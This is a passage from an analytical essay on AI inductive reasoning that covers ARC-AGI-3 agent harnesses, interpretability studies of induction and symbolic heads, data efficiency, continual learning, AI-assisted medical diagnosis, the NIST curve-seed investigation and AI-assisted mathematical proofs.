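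The model matters as well. NVIDIA's object-oriented agent scored only 50.2% with the older GPT-5.5 in place of Sol. With retained reasoning and compaction, Sol still scored only 38.3%, while Astra scored 99.9% with much the same help two months later (on the semi-private games, which are not identical in difficulty). In July a model needed people to build a scientific method into its harness before it could do well, but by September retained reasoning and compaction were enough.

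The induction premise applies to the model and harness together. But if people have to design a new harness for each kind of problem, some of the system's apparent range comes from their work. Astra's results with the Provider Adapter are therefore stronger evidence of flexible reasoning than equally high scores from a harness built for these games.

### An agent that records its failed hypotheses

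Frieder (2026), in *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents*, describes a contest entry that makes the process of induction unusually easy to follow. Suppose a game contains a closed door and a blue tile. The agent would proceed roughly like this:

1. It guesses that stepping on the tile opens the door.
2. It sends the game a short batch of moves that takes its character onto the tile, then looks at the result. After a long batch, it would be harder to tell which move had caused a change.
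3. If the door opens, it writes the rule in a file of confirmed rules. If the door stays shut, it records the guess as ruled out.
4. It saves any useful code, such as a script that finds the shortest path through a maze, for later levels.
5. When the conversation becomes too long for the model to take in, the agent continues in a new one with the same files.

The list of failed guesses matters in the last step because, without it, the agent might walk back to the blue tile after every restart.

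Nobody trains the model's weights on the test games, so everything the agent learns about a game is in its files and its current input. The language model itself decides what to explore; Frieder didn't train a separate network for this. He used an open model, Qwen3.8-Flash-Next, and compressed it to run on a single graphics card for nine hours. The agent scored 75.56% on the public leaderboard for ARC-AGI-3. For ARC-AGI-2, several agents separately write and test programs that transform the grids, and another agent checks and revises their answers. That system scored 87.22%.

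Frieder attributes these results to a combination of many design and engineering choices, including how fast the model runs. The scores therefore don't measure how much the hypothesis files contribute.

Step 3 is a simple case of Bayes' rule. These games involve no chance, so under each complete hypothesis, what happens next has a probability of either 1 or 0. *Memento 3*, which describes an agent that maintains a rulebook for each game, states that an observation removes the hypotheses it contradicts and leaves the relative odds of the others unchanged. Say the agent gives a 50% chance to "the tile opens the door", 30% to "the key opens it" and 20% to "it opens after ten moves". If it steps on the tile early on and the door stays shut, the first hypothesis drops to zero and the other two rise to 60% and 40%, still at odds of 3 to 2.

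Rodionov (2026), in *Executable World Models for ARC-AGI-3 in the Era of Coding Agents*, adds a preference for simplicity. The agent writes the rules as a program, checks that the program reproduces everything seen so far, and then rewrites it in a simpler form. This is a rough, workable version of Solomonoff's preference for short programs. According to ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI Community Leaderboard*, a later version of the agent scored 99% on the public games, and another entry, Ryan Brown's Retrodict, scored 99.9%. Retrodict requires a proposed rule to account for the recorded history before the agent uses any moves on it.

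Some agents still fail to test their beliefs. *Tracing the Thoughts of a Coding Agent Playing ARC-AGI-3* describes an agent that inferred from a bar on the screen how many moves it had. It recorded this number under "CONFIRMED MECHANICS" and treated it as fact from then on. Written records help an agent remember, but they can also lead it to stop questioning a guess.

*Guessing Without Momentum* (2026), a study of the same Qwen model in a different harness, warns that completing a level doesn't prove that the player has understood it. A player who picks up a key and steps on a blue tile just before the door opens may not know which action mattered. The misunderstanding does no harm until a later level has a tile but no key. Further checking isn't always worthwhile, because it takes computing time and extra moves lower the score.

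*Schema* provides the clearest evidence on how agents revise hypotheses, because its developers tested the system with parts removed. In one game, the agent assumed that it could use its energy stations more than once. Without automatic checks, it continued for 42 actions after its predictions first failed, returned to a station it had already used up, and ran out of energy. Across ten games without the checks, 58% of actions came after a prediction had failed. The model could form a good hypothesis but often kept acting on it after its predictions failed, which is why a harness that forces it to check them can help so much.

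Writing the rules as a program also helped. On one level, an agent that described the rules in prose kept rethinking how the pieces connected and took 1,219 actions, while Schema listed the possible arrangements systematically and took 279. Finding the right rule was only part of the problem, because an agent also had to plan its moves. On another level, an agent had a program that correctly predicted all 252 recorded moves, but it had to plan its route by hand and took 233 actions, compared with 65 for Schema.

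### Astra's notation

GPT-6 Astra developed its own shorthand for describing the games. In one game, the player lengthens, shortens and rotates coloured mechanisms. Astra wrote the plan "extend8 to3; retract10 to2; shorten8 to1", in which 8 and 10 are the colours of the parts to move. Another note, "9−=(39,4), rotate=(49,18), 14+=(59,11)", records where to click for each operation. In a different game, "P=(24,20), empty, facing west" gives the player's position and direction, with "empty" meaning that the player is carrying nothing.

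These notes separate what is on the screen, what each control does and what to do next. Astra's description can be reused when the next level moves the pieces, whereas a player who had only memorised a successful series of clicks would have to start again. In the standard harness, the model itself relied on the notes to carry its conclusions forward.

ARC Prize also tested Astra in PRO-LONG, a harness in which the model can search a complete record of the game and run its own code. In a maze game, Astra extended its model of the game as new evidence came in. It began with a program for finding routes, added a second when it had to fight guards, and added a third when the guards began to patrol. It also wrote a program to compare its predictions with what it saw, the kind of check that Schema's developers had built into their harness. ARC Prize chose these examples because they were interesting,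 and they may be tidier than Astra's usual notes.

### How the results bear on the four criteria

The evidence is strongest on efficiency. Astra needed about half as many actions as the human baseline in games it had not seen before. The comparison isn't perfect, because Astra could write notes and the people had no scratch pad. People may also have pressed keys more freely than they would have if each press had carried a penalty. But OpenAI says its models have no information about how the test is scored either, at least in its own experiments with Sol.

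The games also test choice of evidence, which the grid puzzles don't. A player who explores badly wastes actions, so a low action count is evidence of good exploration. In the button game of Guiomar and colleagues, most models chose their evidence worse than people did, and the newer models' results on ARC-AGI-3 suggest that this weakness has shrunk. However, one failed attempt can refute a rule in ARC-AGI-3, while one press in the button game can't, because even the biased button sometimes lights up green. AI research is more like the button game, because the same training run can turn out differently with a different random starting point. Success at ARC-AGI-3 doesn't show that a model will repeat an experiment the right number of times before accepting the result.

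A model could not have scored 100% without revising mistaken rules, because later levels introduce mechanics that the earlier ones lack. The Schema experiments suggest that models from mid-2026 needed help doing this. Astra did well without a harness that forced it to check its rules.

The range of this ability is harder to judge. The hidden games have different rules, so a model can't solve them by recalling answers. Floridi and colleagues compare a language model to a student who can only repeat a familiar format. That comparison fits these results poorly if "format" means the rules of a particular game. It fits better if "format" means grid games in general, because all the games use the same kind of screen and controls, follow fixed rules and have a definite goal. ARC Prize says that the games have "a tightly bounded scope and format" and lack the complexity of the real world. It also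 said at the launch that solving them all would not prove that anyone had built artificial general intelligence.

### Practice, and a test of new ideas

Developers can train a model for a test without seeing the hidden puzzles. For *Continual-ARC*, seven AI agents wrote 116 candidate rules in the style of ARC-AGI-2, and a company could produce far more. Training a model on such puzzles would be what Chollet called buying skill. *ARC Prize 2025* (2026), the technical report on that year's contest, argued that AI reasoning remained "fundamentally constrained to knowledge coverage", meaning that models reasoned well only in areas their training had covered.

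In July 2026, Claude Opus 5 solved 90.4% of the puzzles in ARC-AGI-2, whose format had been public for over a year, but scored only 30.2% on the newer ARC-AGI-3. This gap is much weaker evidence of narrow training than it looks. Part of it comes from the harness, the software that connects the model to the games, since NVIDIA's system scored 100% with the same model. ARC-AGI-3 also requires the model to explore, which is a different skill from studying the examples given in ARC-AGI-2.

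Contest results raise the same difficulty, because at least some of the skill belongs to the people who spent months improving the software for one kind of game. The first mid-year prize for ARC-AGI-3 went to The Duck, a harness from the company Tufa Labs in which a small open model plays by writing and running code (ARC Prize, 2026). The three winners of the second mid-year prize all built on The Duck, and Tufa Labs won the final with 72.56%. Case and Danger's AlexNot, which uses no neural network, still solves 13.33% of the public ARC-AGI-2 puzzles.

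Targeted practice would matter less if AI companies could also train models on thousands of AI research problems. But checking the answer to a research question may take months of computing, whereas checking a puzzle takes seconds. A model that needs heavy practice in every new format would have trouble with research problems unlike any earlier ones. The most informative result would be a model's score on a new kind of test within a week of the test's release, using a harness that preserves the model's memory but has no software designed for that test.

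ARC Prize plans to release ARC-AGI-4 in the first quarter of 2027. Faisal reports that it will target the "invention gap", with tasks that require new ideas instead of the application of known ones. It may therefore test how well AI systems invent ideas, the part of induction that Bayes' rule leaves out. The rules in ARC-AGI-3 may be combined in new ways, but they use familiar ingredients such as doors, keys, energy and patrols.

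A test of invention will be difficult to design. If a task has one correct answer, the designers have already thought of it, and a model's training data may include something similar. They could instead reward any idea that works, but it would then be hard to compare models with humans, because most people rarely invent anything. A low score when the test launches would be evidence against the claim that AI systems have this ability now. It would be much weaker evidence about whether they will have it soon, because the best score on ARC-AGI-3 rose from 0.51% to 99.9% in under six months, partly because of a better harness.

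## How models infer rules internally, and how much data they need

Two models can reach the same answer to a puzzle in different ways, and their scores don't show the difference. Researchers can learn more from open models, whose weights anyone can download, by recording the activity inside the network, changing part of it, and seeing what happens to the answer.

### Copying a pattern

A transformer's attention mechanism consists of many attention heads, small units that each move information from some positions in the input to others. During training, some of these become induction heads. Suppose the input is a string of made-up words:

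```
blick dax tove blick ...
```

When *blick* appears a second time, an induction head makes the model more likely to predict *dax*, because *dax* followed *blick* the first time. *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning* (2025) explains that this takes two layers of the network. A head in an earlier layer adds information about the preceding word to the position of *dax*, so that position holds something like "*dax*, preceded by *blick*". At the second *blick*, the induction head in a later layer finds the position marked "preceded by *blick*" and copies its word.

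*In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (2022) defines induction heads by two operations, matching and copying. *Induction Heads as an Essential Mechanism for Pattern Matching in In-context Learning* (2024) reports that about 3% of the heads in Meta's Llama-3-8B match earlier words strongly enough to count as induction heads.

An induction head does perform a very simple kind of induction, since it treats what followed last time as likely to follow again. That is close to the habit Hume described. But it can't handle this sequence:

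```
blick dax blick
tove wug tove
fep zim ...
```

Most people would continue with *fep*, because the third word in each line repeats the first. An induction head would look for an earlier *zim* and find none. The rule specifies which positions match, whatever the words are, so a solver needs something like algebraic variables. Copying is much easier to build into a model. *Copy-Paste Language Models* (2026) describes models with a separate copying component. These models copied better than ordinary models of the same size while using 4 induction heads instead of 13 to 15.

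### From words to symbols

Yang, Campbell and colleagues (2025), in *Emergent Symbolic Mechanisms Support Abstract Reasoning in Large Language Models*, looked for the missing machinery. They gave models two complete examples of a pattern, either ABA or ABB, and the first two items of a third. The items were random fragments of text, so the model couldn't rely on having seen them together. Llama-3.1 70B completed 95% of the patterns correctly. Yang and colleagues found that it did so in three stages:

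1. In early layers, *symbol abstraction heads* compare the items within each example and label them by role. In the made-up words above, *blick* and *tove* both become A.
2. In middle layers, *symbolic induction heads* use the labels from the earlier examples to predict that the next item is an A.
3. In late layers, *retrieval heads* look up which word is A in the current line, and the model outputs *fep*.

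To test this account, they copied activity from one prompt into another, a method known as activation patching. These two prompts show the idea, with one complete example each instead of two:

```
Prompt 1:   sun pen sun   cup hat ...
Prompt 2:   pen sun sun   hat cup ...
```

The right answer to both prompts is *cup*, but prompt 1 repeats the first word of each group and prompt 2 repeats the second. If a head carries only the word *cup*, copying its activity from prompt 2 into prompt 1 should change nothing. If it carries the symbol B, the copying should make the model repeat the second word in prompt 1 and answer *hat*. Copying the activity of heads in the first two stages had the effect expected if they carry symbols. Yang and colleagues identified the retrieval heads with a different pair of prompts, which followed the same rule but had the last two words in opposite orders.

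They also tested what happened when they switched heads off. As they switched off the heads that mattered most in the patching test, the probability of the correct answer quickly fell to zero. When they switched off other heads instead, it took nearly all of them to have the same effect. The symbolic induction heads were mostly different from the ordinary induction heads, with a correlation of only 0.11 between the two sets of scores.

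The same three stages appeared in every Gemma-2, Qwen2.5 and Llama-3.1 model tested. The four GPT-2 models, which are older and smaller, did badly at the task and showed no robust sign of symbol abstraction heads. The three stages also appeared in letter-string and word analogies. But word analogies often relied on different heads from the other tasks, so the models seem to use a common strategy across tasks without having a single component for inferring rules.

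ABA and ABB are very simple rules, and psychologists have used them to study rule learning in infants. The heads' output also retained some information about the particular words, so the symbols were not perfectly abstract. Yang and colleagues point out that people's reasoning also depends on content.

Wessel found in *In-Context Learning Amplifies a Latent Symbolic Circuit* that the three stages already work before a model answers reliably. Patching in activity from prompts with a different number of examples raised one-example accuracy from 17% to 88%. A model can therefore score low after one example because the signal is weak, even though it already has the mechanism.

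### Where the symbols come from

In *What drives the emergence of symbolic mechanisms in large language models?*, Li and Webb (2026) trained small networks from scratch on ABA and ABB sequences. They measured how often replacing the internal symbol made a network give the answer that the other rule required. This almost never happened with 200 different training examples, but happened every time with 100,000. A network trained on 100 different words switched answers in 5% of cases if it had learned two rules, but in 95% if it had learned ten.

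The network's design mattered much less. A plain network without attention switched every time, though it needed about twice as many training steps as the transformer to master the task. This weakens arguments that neural networks need built-in mechanisms for handling symbols.

Another of Li and Webb's experiments shows that a model can score well without learning the rule. They trained some networks on data in which each word always played the same role, so that *cup*, for example, was always an A. These networks did well on new sequences that kept this regularity. When Li and Webb reversed the roles, the networks with a small vocabulary failed because they had learned which words went with which roles instead of the rule. Much larger models took a similar shortcut on the altered riddles.

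The small networks reproduced only the first stage of the mechanism in large language models, and applied the rule differently. Li and Webb suspect that the later stages require a greater variety of rules. If they are right, developers could widen a model's range by diversifying its training data.

### Comparing models with brain recordings

*Large Language Models Show Signs of Alignment with Human Neurocognition* (Pinier, Acuña Vargas and colleagues, 2025) compared activity inside models with human brain activity. Twenty-five people saw patterns of eight icons, such as ABCDDCBA, with the last icon missing, and had to choose the missing icon from four options. Scalp electrodes recorded their brain activity while a camera tracked their eyes. Eight open models solved the same 400 problems with words in place of icons.

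People got 83% right on average. The three largest models scored between 75% and 82%, but all eight models averaged only 41%. A model's accuracy was a poor predictor of whether the same patterns were hard for it as for people. Phi-4 got only 32% right, but it matched people more closely in this respect than Llama-3.3-70B, one of the two most accurate models.

Pinier and colleagues compared patterns of similarity in the brain and the models, because a voltage on the scalp can't be compared directly with a number inside a network. For each of the 28 possible pairs of eight patterns, they measured how different the brain's responses to the two patterns were and how different the model's activity was. They then correlated the brain differences with the model differences. For electrodes at the front of the head, the average correlation across the eight models was 0.609 while people were looking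 at the sequence, 0.162 around the moment when they pressed a key, and 0.024 while they rested before a problem. About 1% of the possible ways to shuffle the pattern labels produced a match as strong as 0.609.

That figure uses brain data averaged over 24 people. The average correlation for individuals was lower, at 0.188, partly because averaging removes differences between people. The experiment also can't rule out the simpler explanation that brains and models were both responding to visual or verbal variety as well as the abstract pattern. For example, AAABAAAB contains two different icons, while ABCDEEDC contains five.

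Even a perfect match between brains and models would show only that they treat the same patterns as similar. They could still find the missing item by different steps, as Pinier and colleagues acknowledge. The induction premise is about how well a system performs, so it doesn't require such a match. A system that organised patterns just as a brain does could still choose bad experiments.

Studies of internal mechanisms are more useful for predicting where performance will break down. Yang and colleagues found that the model's answer depended on a symbol that applied to arbitrary items, which is evidence against the view that models only reproduce familiar strings of words. But the models in these studies are far weaker than those that now solve ARC-AGI-3, and the rules are far simpler than the ones researchers look for.

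### The text behind a model and the words a child hears

Models need far more language than children do. In *Baby Scale*, Feng, Tan and Frank (2026) estimate that children receive between 10 million and 100 million words of early input, while modern language models are trained on between 1 trillion and 10 trillion.

Estimates for children depend on what researchers count. *What exactly is Universal Grammar, and has anyone seen it?* assumes that a child hears language for eight hours a day from age one to five, or 11,680 hours in total. At 3,600 words an hour, that is about 42 million words. *Bias Dynamics in BabyLMs* (2026) gives about 100 million words by age 13, and *The Holistic Storage of Verb+Up Phrases in Text-based and Audio-based Language Models* (2026) gives about 350 million for a person of college age.

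The Chinese company DeepSeek (2026) trained its V4-Pro model on 33 trillion tokens, about 94,000 times the college-aged person's 350 million words. This overstates the gap because some words take more than one token, but even at two tokens per word the ratio would be about 47,000.

The BabyLM contest tests what models can learn from an amount of text closer to what a child encounters. In its larger English track, models can train on a collection of up to 100 million words and see up to a billion words in total, counting repeats, according to *Data-Efficient Language Modeling* (2026). *The Limitations of Large Language Models for Understanding Human Language and Cognition* notes that even the most impressive entries had failed to produce and understand basic questions, which children can do by the age of two.

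Feng and colleagues trained models on 2.8 million tokens of transcribed conversation from 20 families. One model picked the grammatical sentence from a pair 67% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing, but it did no better than chance on basic knowledge of the world. The transcripts are a small sample, though. *Structured Semantic Knowledge Can Emerge Automatically from Predicting Word Sequences* estimates that a typical working-class American child receives about 6.5 million words a year.

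### Data for one new task

All these figures concern the data needed to build a model. The criterion of economy concerns how many observations the finished system needs for a new problem, which can be few even if training took an enormous amount of data. An ARC-AGI-2 puzzle provides only a few examples, and GPT-6 Astra learned new games in fewer moves than most people. A company also pays for the training text once and can then run many copies of the model.

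The two amounts are hard to separate in practice, because a problem may be less new to a model than it looks. They are easier to separate in small systems with little or no earlier training, since the builders know exactly what data those systems were trained on.

*44% on ARC-AGI-1 in 67 cents* describes a small transformer that started with random weights and trained for an hour and a half on one graphics card. Its training data consisted of about a thousand puzzles, plus variations with swapped colours or rotated and reflected grids. The data included the example pairs from the test puzzles, but not the answers. The article estimates the total cost of training and testing at 67 cents.

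Much of the score depended on how the designer represented the puzzles. When the network received each grid as a single line of squares, without their positions in the grid, the score fell from 44% to 24%. Removing the label that identified each puzzle had the same effect. Critics objected that people don't study all the test puzzles at once. When the network trained on each puzzle separately, it scored 20%. ARC Prize reports that CompressARC, another tiny network that learns from one puzzle at a time, also scored 20%.

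Case and Danger's program searcher, AlexNot, needs no training data. It uses hand-written routines that detect basic features of a grid, such as movement, number and sameness, to guide its search for a short program. Each puzzle takes 30 seconds on an ordinary processor and costs $0.000035. Combined with the neural network that won the 2025 contest, AlexNot scored 31.53% on the contest leaderboard.

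| System | What it starts with or learns from | ARC-AGI-1 | ARC-AGI-2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small transformer | About 1,000 puzzles | 44% | 7% |
| The same, one puzzle at a time | The examples in one puzzle | 20% | – |
| CompressARC | The examples in one puzzle | 20% | – |
| AlexNot | Hand-written routines and the examples in one puzzle | – | 13.33% |

These results show that some inductive reasoning doesn't need an internet-sized training set. But these systems can do only a narrow range of tasks. The transformer's score drops to 7% on the harder puzzles, and none of the systems could read a research paper. *44% on ARC-AGI-1 in 67 cents* argues that large models' rising scores come mostly from practice on artificial puzzles, and that these models do not learn efficiently at all. Astra's efficiency in the hidden games of ARC-AGI-3 counts against the second claim.

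### Do evolution and schooling make the comparison unfair?

AlexNot's designers supplied its routines, and people are also born with a head start. *The Missing Half of Language Learning in Current Developmental Language Models* reports the criticism that children have innate biases and learn through their bodies, social contact and immediate feedback, while language models learn from static text. A child who hears "cup" can usually see the cup, reach for it and find out what happens when it falls, and a count of the words the child hears leaves all of this out. On this view, some of a model's trillions of tokens make up for lacking what evolution and the senses give a child.

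A physics student learns Newton's laws in an afternoon, with well-chosen examples and a teacher to correct mistakes. A count of the words in the lesson leaves out the centuries of work that went into choosing them.

But evolution can't have supplied much specific knowledge, because the human genome has about three billion letters, which fit into less than a gigabyte, while 33 trillion tokens take up many thousands of times as much. Evolution could have provided a good way of learning and some basic expectations about objects and people, but nothing about calculus or neural networks. Models benefit from schooling too, because educated people wrote much of the text they are trained on, including textbooks. If evolution did give people a better way of learning, that is still an advantage over current models.

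The word counts are therefore a poor measure of whose learning method is better, but they do point to a practical risk. AI companies already have trillions of tokens, so step 2 of the argument doesn't require models to learn from as few words as a child does. However, models do have to work at the edge of a field, where little text exists. If a model can learn from a few examples only because it has read thousands of similar cases, it will need more experiments there than a good human researcher.

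### Learning that lasts

A researcher six months into a project knows which dataset has bad labels, which measurements to distrust and which promising ideas have already failed. Most deployed models have fixed weights, so they retain such knowledge only while it stays in their input. DeepSeek's V4 models can take in a million tokens at once. Chan and colleagues' estimate of the AI workforce uses 500,000 tokens for a day's work, so a million tokens would cover two days. Six months of work would fill the input more than 60 times.

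The obvious remedy is to keep training the model as it works, which researchers call continual learning. The main obstacle is catastrophic forgetting, in which learning something new damages what a network already knew. *Continual Learning in Transition*, a survey by Hou, Zhang and colleagues (2026), cites evidence that repeated training on new instructions weakened models' reasoning and reading comprehension. Reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from the results of its own attempts, tends to cause less forgetting than training on examples collected elsewhere. Some apparent forgetting is recoverable because the model still has the knowledge but no longer applies it to the task.

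Much recent work keeps the model's weights fixed and builds learning into the harness instead. In *Learning on the Job*, Tablan, Taylor and Bernhem (2026) gave models an external memory that turns each success, failure or correction into a plain-language rule. The success rates of Mistral Large and Claude Sonnet 5 rose as the memory filled, while their rates without it stayed level. All three authors work for The Memory Company, so they have an interest in the result.

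If an agent adds to its notes after every problem and rereads all of them each time, the notes eventually outgrow its context window. *Decoupling Memory from Context* (2026) proposes retrieving a limited number of relevant notes instead, which keeps the input about the same length. But the agent then faces Fodor's problem again, because it has to identify which notes are relevant.

No single method works best for every kind of change. *When Does Continual Learning Require Learning* (2026) compared several and found that methods that compress the input saved computation but did not make models much better at learning new tasks. Reinforcement learning during use was the most effective way to update a model's knowledge, but it was sensitive to unreliable feedback. Feedback in research is often unreliable, since a bug can make a good idea fail. DeepSeek still lists online learning, in which a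 model updates itself as it works, among the approaches to explore in future.

Companies can also include what their agents have learned in the training of the next model, although that takes months. Updating the weights every day would be faster, but *In-Cell Learning* (2026) considers the loss of testing a bigger problem than the computing time. Every benchmark result, safety review and integration test applies to one particular set of weights, so a research agent whose weights changed overnight would be an untested model the next morning.

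## Discoveries and diagnoses made with AI

In the autumn of 2026, people working with AI systems announced new results in mathematics and cryptography, and a disputed finding in biology. Microsoft researchers also published a study in which an AI system diagnosed patients by choosing which evidence to request. These cases are closer to real research than a grid game, whose designer knows the answer in advance, although people contributed to all of them.

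### Diagnosing patients step by step

Diagnosis is abduction from symptoms to a disease. Most tests of AI diagnosis provide all the findings at once and a list of possible answers, which removes two of the hardest parts of the job: deciding what to find out, and dropping a first impression when a result contradicts it. The Microsoft study, published in *Science* on 22 October 2026, includes both.

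An earlier version of *Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models* (Nori, Daswani and colleagues, 2025) explained the method. It uses 304 consecutive difficult cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*. The solver starts with two or three sentences about the patient, for example that a 29-year-old woman has a sore throat and bleeding near her tonsils, and that antibiotics have not helped. It can then ask questions, order tests or commit to a diagnosis. A language model called the Gatekeeper has the full case file and reveals a finding only when the solver asks for it. Another model compares the final diagnosis with the published one and accepts it if both would lead to largely the same treatment.

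Microsoft's MAI-DxO system prompts one language model to play five doctors. The first ranks the three most likely diseases and updates their probabilities after each finding. The second picks the tests that best distinguish between these diseases. The third argues against the leading diagnosis and suggests tests that could refute it. The fourth monitors costs, and the fifth checks for errors.

One patient in hospital for alcohol withdrawal had drunk hand sanitiser. On its own, OpenAI's o3 settled on a bad reaction to antibiotics, ordered a brain scan and other expensive tests, and got the diagnosis wrong at a cost of $3,431. When run inside MAI-DxO, the same model considered from the first round that the patient might have swallowed something toxic in the hospital. It asked about hand sanitiser before ordering any tests, and the patient admitted drinking it. A test for toxic alcohols supported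 the diagnosis, and the total cost was $795.

The Chinese news site 凤凰网, in *顶刊给“AI医生”正名* (2026), describes another case from the study. A patient had weak legs, bruises, bleeding gums and missing teeth. GPT-5 alone focused on nerve damage and never found the cause. MAI-DxO connected the bleeding gums with an earlier stomach operation and a diet with little fruit, suspected scurvy, and confirmed it with a vitamin C test. GPT-5 alone had overlooked relevant facts, as Fodor's argument predicts, but the harness compensated for this.

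On the journal cases, MAI-DxO was right 83% of the time. Generalist physicians were right 36% of the time, even though they could use textbooks and the internet, as Lapid (2026) reports in *Microsoft develops AI tool that can diagnose ‘sequentially’ like a doctor*. Microsoft AI's *Building Medical Superintelligence* (2026) reports that MAI-DxO scored 80% and physicians 47% on more typical emergency cases.

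These gaps don't measure reasoning alone. A language model has read about far more diseases than any one doctor can remember, so it could win on knowledge even if it reasoned no better. In the 2025 version of the study, physicians worked without reference materials and scored only 20%, which suggests that looking things up matters a great deal. A better way to isolate the reasoning is to compare the same model with and without the harness, since its medical knowledge is the same in both. The 2025 version allows this comparison:

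| Solver | Correct diagnoses | Average cost per case |
|---|---|---|
| o3 alone | 78.6% | $7,850 |
| o3 in MAI-DxO, no budget limit | 81.9% | $4,735 |
| o3 in MAI-DxO, limited budget | 79.9% | $2,396 |
| Several MAI-DxO panels combined | 85.5% | $7,184 |
| 21 physicians (56 most recent cases only) | 19.9% | $2,963 |

With no budget limit, the harness raised o3's accuracy only by an amount that could be due to chance, but it cut costs by 40%. The model had been ordering many unnecessary tests. Weaker models gained more accuracy, and the average gain across models was 11 percentage points. Nori and colleagues read cases where o3 with and without the harness disagreed, and found that o3 alone seemed to stick to its first impression, as the agents in the Schema experiments did without automatic checks. Newer models need less help of this kind. Сизов (2026), in *Microsoft каже, що їхній штучний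 інтелект перевершує діагностику лікарів у складних випадках*, notes that much of the improvement in the 2026 results came from stronger underlying models.

He also points out that such difficult cases usually go to specialists or teams of doctors, none of whom took part. The journal cases are also unusual because every patient has something wrong. A system that suspected a rare disease in everyone would not be penalized for it here, but it would frighten a lot of healthy people in a clinic. A family doctor needs a Bayesian prior that gives rare diseases a lower probability.

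The simulation is also simpler than diagnosis in a hospital. If the solver orders a test that the real doctors never did, the Gatekeeper makes up a realistic result, because answering "not available" would hint that the solver was on the wrong track. Physicians reviewed 508 of the Gatekeeper's answers and found none that gave the diagnosis away. But real patients forget things, and the man with the hand sanitiser might not have told a real doctor about it. Memorisation is less of a concern, because MAI-DxO did about as well on the 56 most recent cases, most of which the journal published after the models' training data ended. Microsoft next plans to test the system on patients in the emergency waiting room of a Boston hospital, according to Lapid.

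### Where the seeds came from

The second case is an investigation into the origin of curves used in ECDSA, a common standard for digital signatures that relies on a small set of such mathematical curves. Each of the curves in question comes from a "seed", an arbitrary 160-bit number that a scrambling function called a hash turns into part of the curve's formula. The US National Security Agency (NSA) supplied the seeds for a standard adopted in 2000 and, according to Anthropic's *Claude reveals ECDSA curve origins* (2026), did not explain where it got them.

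That silence left room for several hypotheses:

| Hypothesis | What it implies |
|---|---|
| Backdoor | The NSA tried huge numbers of seeds until one gave a curve that it knew how to break |
| Joke phrase | Each seed is the hash of an English sentence, perhaps with a counter added |
| Clock | Each seed is the output of an ordinary random number generator that started from the time of day |

Suspecting a backdoor in the NIST curves was not paranoid. Cook (2026) recalls in *Cloud of suspicion lifted from NIST curves* that the NSA did put one in a different standard, a random number generator called Dual_EC_DRBG. The other explanation of the curves came from Jerry Solinas, an NSA employee who remembered hashing a message along the lines of "Give Bob and Jerry a raise". Amateur investigators followed his recollection, and the cryptographer Filippo Valsorda announced a bounty in 2023 for finding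 the message.

In October 2026 an internal version of Claude found in under half an hour that the third hypothesis was right. According to *The NIST Elliptic Curves Seeds Bounty Has Been Claimed* (Valsorda, 2026), someone started a standard generator called drand48 from the current time in seconds, took its output 20 bytes at a time, and tried each piece as a seed until one gave a valid curve. Valsorda wrote his own program to repeat the process. Six starting times in 1997 and 1998 reproduce ten of the published seeds.

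This is very unlikely to be a coincidence. Two years contain about 63 million seconds, so checking the first 10,000 seeds from every possible starting time would cover about 630 billion candidates. There are more than 10⁴⁸ possible seeds, so the chance of finding a given seed among the candidates by luck is less than 1 in 10³⁶. Even one match would have been enough to rule out coincidence. The explanation is also very short. Writing out the ten seeds takes 1,600 bits, but six clock times and ten positions in the output take fewer than 300, plus a small program. Solomonoff's prior gives more weight to explanations that shorten the description of the data in this way.

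The use of a clock doesn't by itself clear the NSA, because someone could have waited for a convenient second. Valsorda calculated that a person free to pick any second in the two years, and any of the first 16 suitable curves, would have had about a billion options, or 30 bits of freedom. The cryptographers Daniel Bernstein and Tanja Lange had described a possible backdoor that used 70 bits of freedom, about a trillion times as many options. Valsorda concludes that the new finding rules out that backdoor.

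The procedure yields roughly twice as many valid seeds as the NSA published. Valsorda has found no good explanation for the missing ones, but suggests that an old program may have had a bug.

People chose the problem, and their wording may have mattered. Faridi (2026), in *Anthropic’s Claude AI Resolves Decades-Old Mystery Of NIST Elliptic Curve Seeds*, reports that the Anthropic employee who posed it did not mention the joke phrase. Claude may have known the story anyway, since it was online, but nobody steered it toward that story. Seeding a random number generator from the clock is one of the most common habits in programming, so the right explanation was a familiar one and the case doesn't contradict Larson's prediction. Claude did well to take a dull explanation seriously when people had a more entertaining one.

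### Proofs, and the search for them

The Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how prime numbers are distributed, states that all the important zeros of the Riemann zeta function lie on a single line. Computers had found trillions of these zeros, every one of them on the line, so the inductive evidence was strong. Mathematicians still wanted a proof, because a pattern that holds in every case tested can fail for larger numbers. For example, a standard formula for estimating how many primes there are below a given number comes out too high for every number anyone has tried, but John Littlewood proved in 1914 that it comes out too low for some larger numbers.

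On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann Hypothesis that he had found with Claude, as Understanding AI reported in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (2026). The proof was 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step. The Lean and Mathlib communities certified it the next day in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). Michael Rubinstein, an outside mathematician, confirmed the proof with his own computer checks, and did the same for a 76,000-line version that appeared five days after the first.

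This check is purely deductive. Lean accepts a proof if each step follows from the ones before, regardless of who found it or how many failed attempts came first. But a mathematician halfway through the search for a hard proof may have ten plausible things to try, and nobody can prove in advance which will help. With ten options at each of 20 stages, there are 10²⁰ routes, too many to explore, so success depends on using induction from a few worked cases to guess which route looks promising.

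In an account that Mowshowitz quotes in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), Alpöge says he guided the approach until "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line". He therefore supplied at least some of the early judgement about where to look, which may have been the most inductive part of the work. The proof is strong evidence of what a mathematician and a model can do together, but it doesn't show how Claude would have done alone.

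In another case, the researchers gave the model much more of the credit. If a company wants to connect 1,000 towns with the least possible cable, the network it needs is called a minimum spanning tree. Since the 1990s computer scientists have had a method that finds this network in time proportional to the number of possible links, but the method relies on random choices. For decades no one knew whether a method without randomness could be as fast. On 23 November 2026 Sanjeev Khanna, Aaron Putterman and Junkai Song posted one that is. According to Scott Aaronson's *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen* (2026), they wrote that the main ideas were "entirely generated by AI", specifically GPT-6.2 Astra, "with minimal human intellectual intervention". They described their own part as verifying, simplifying and clarifying.

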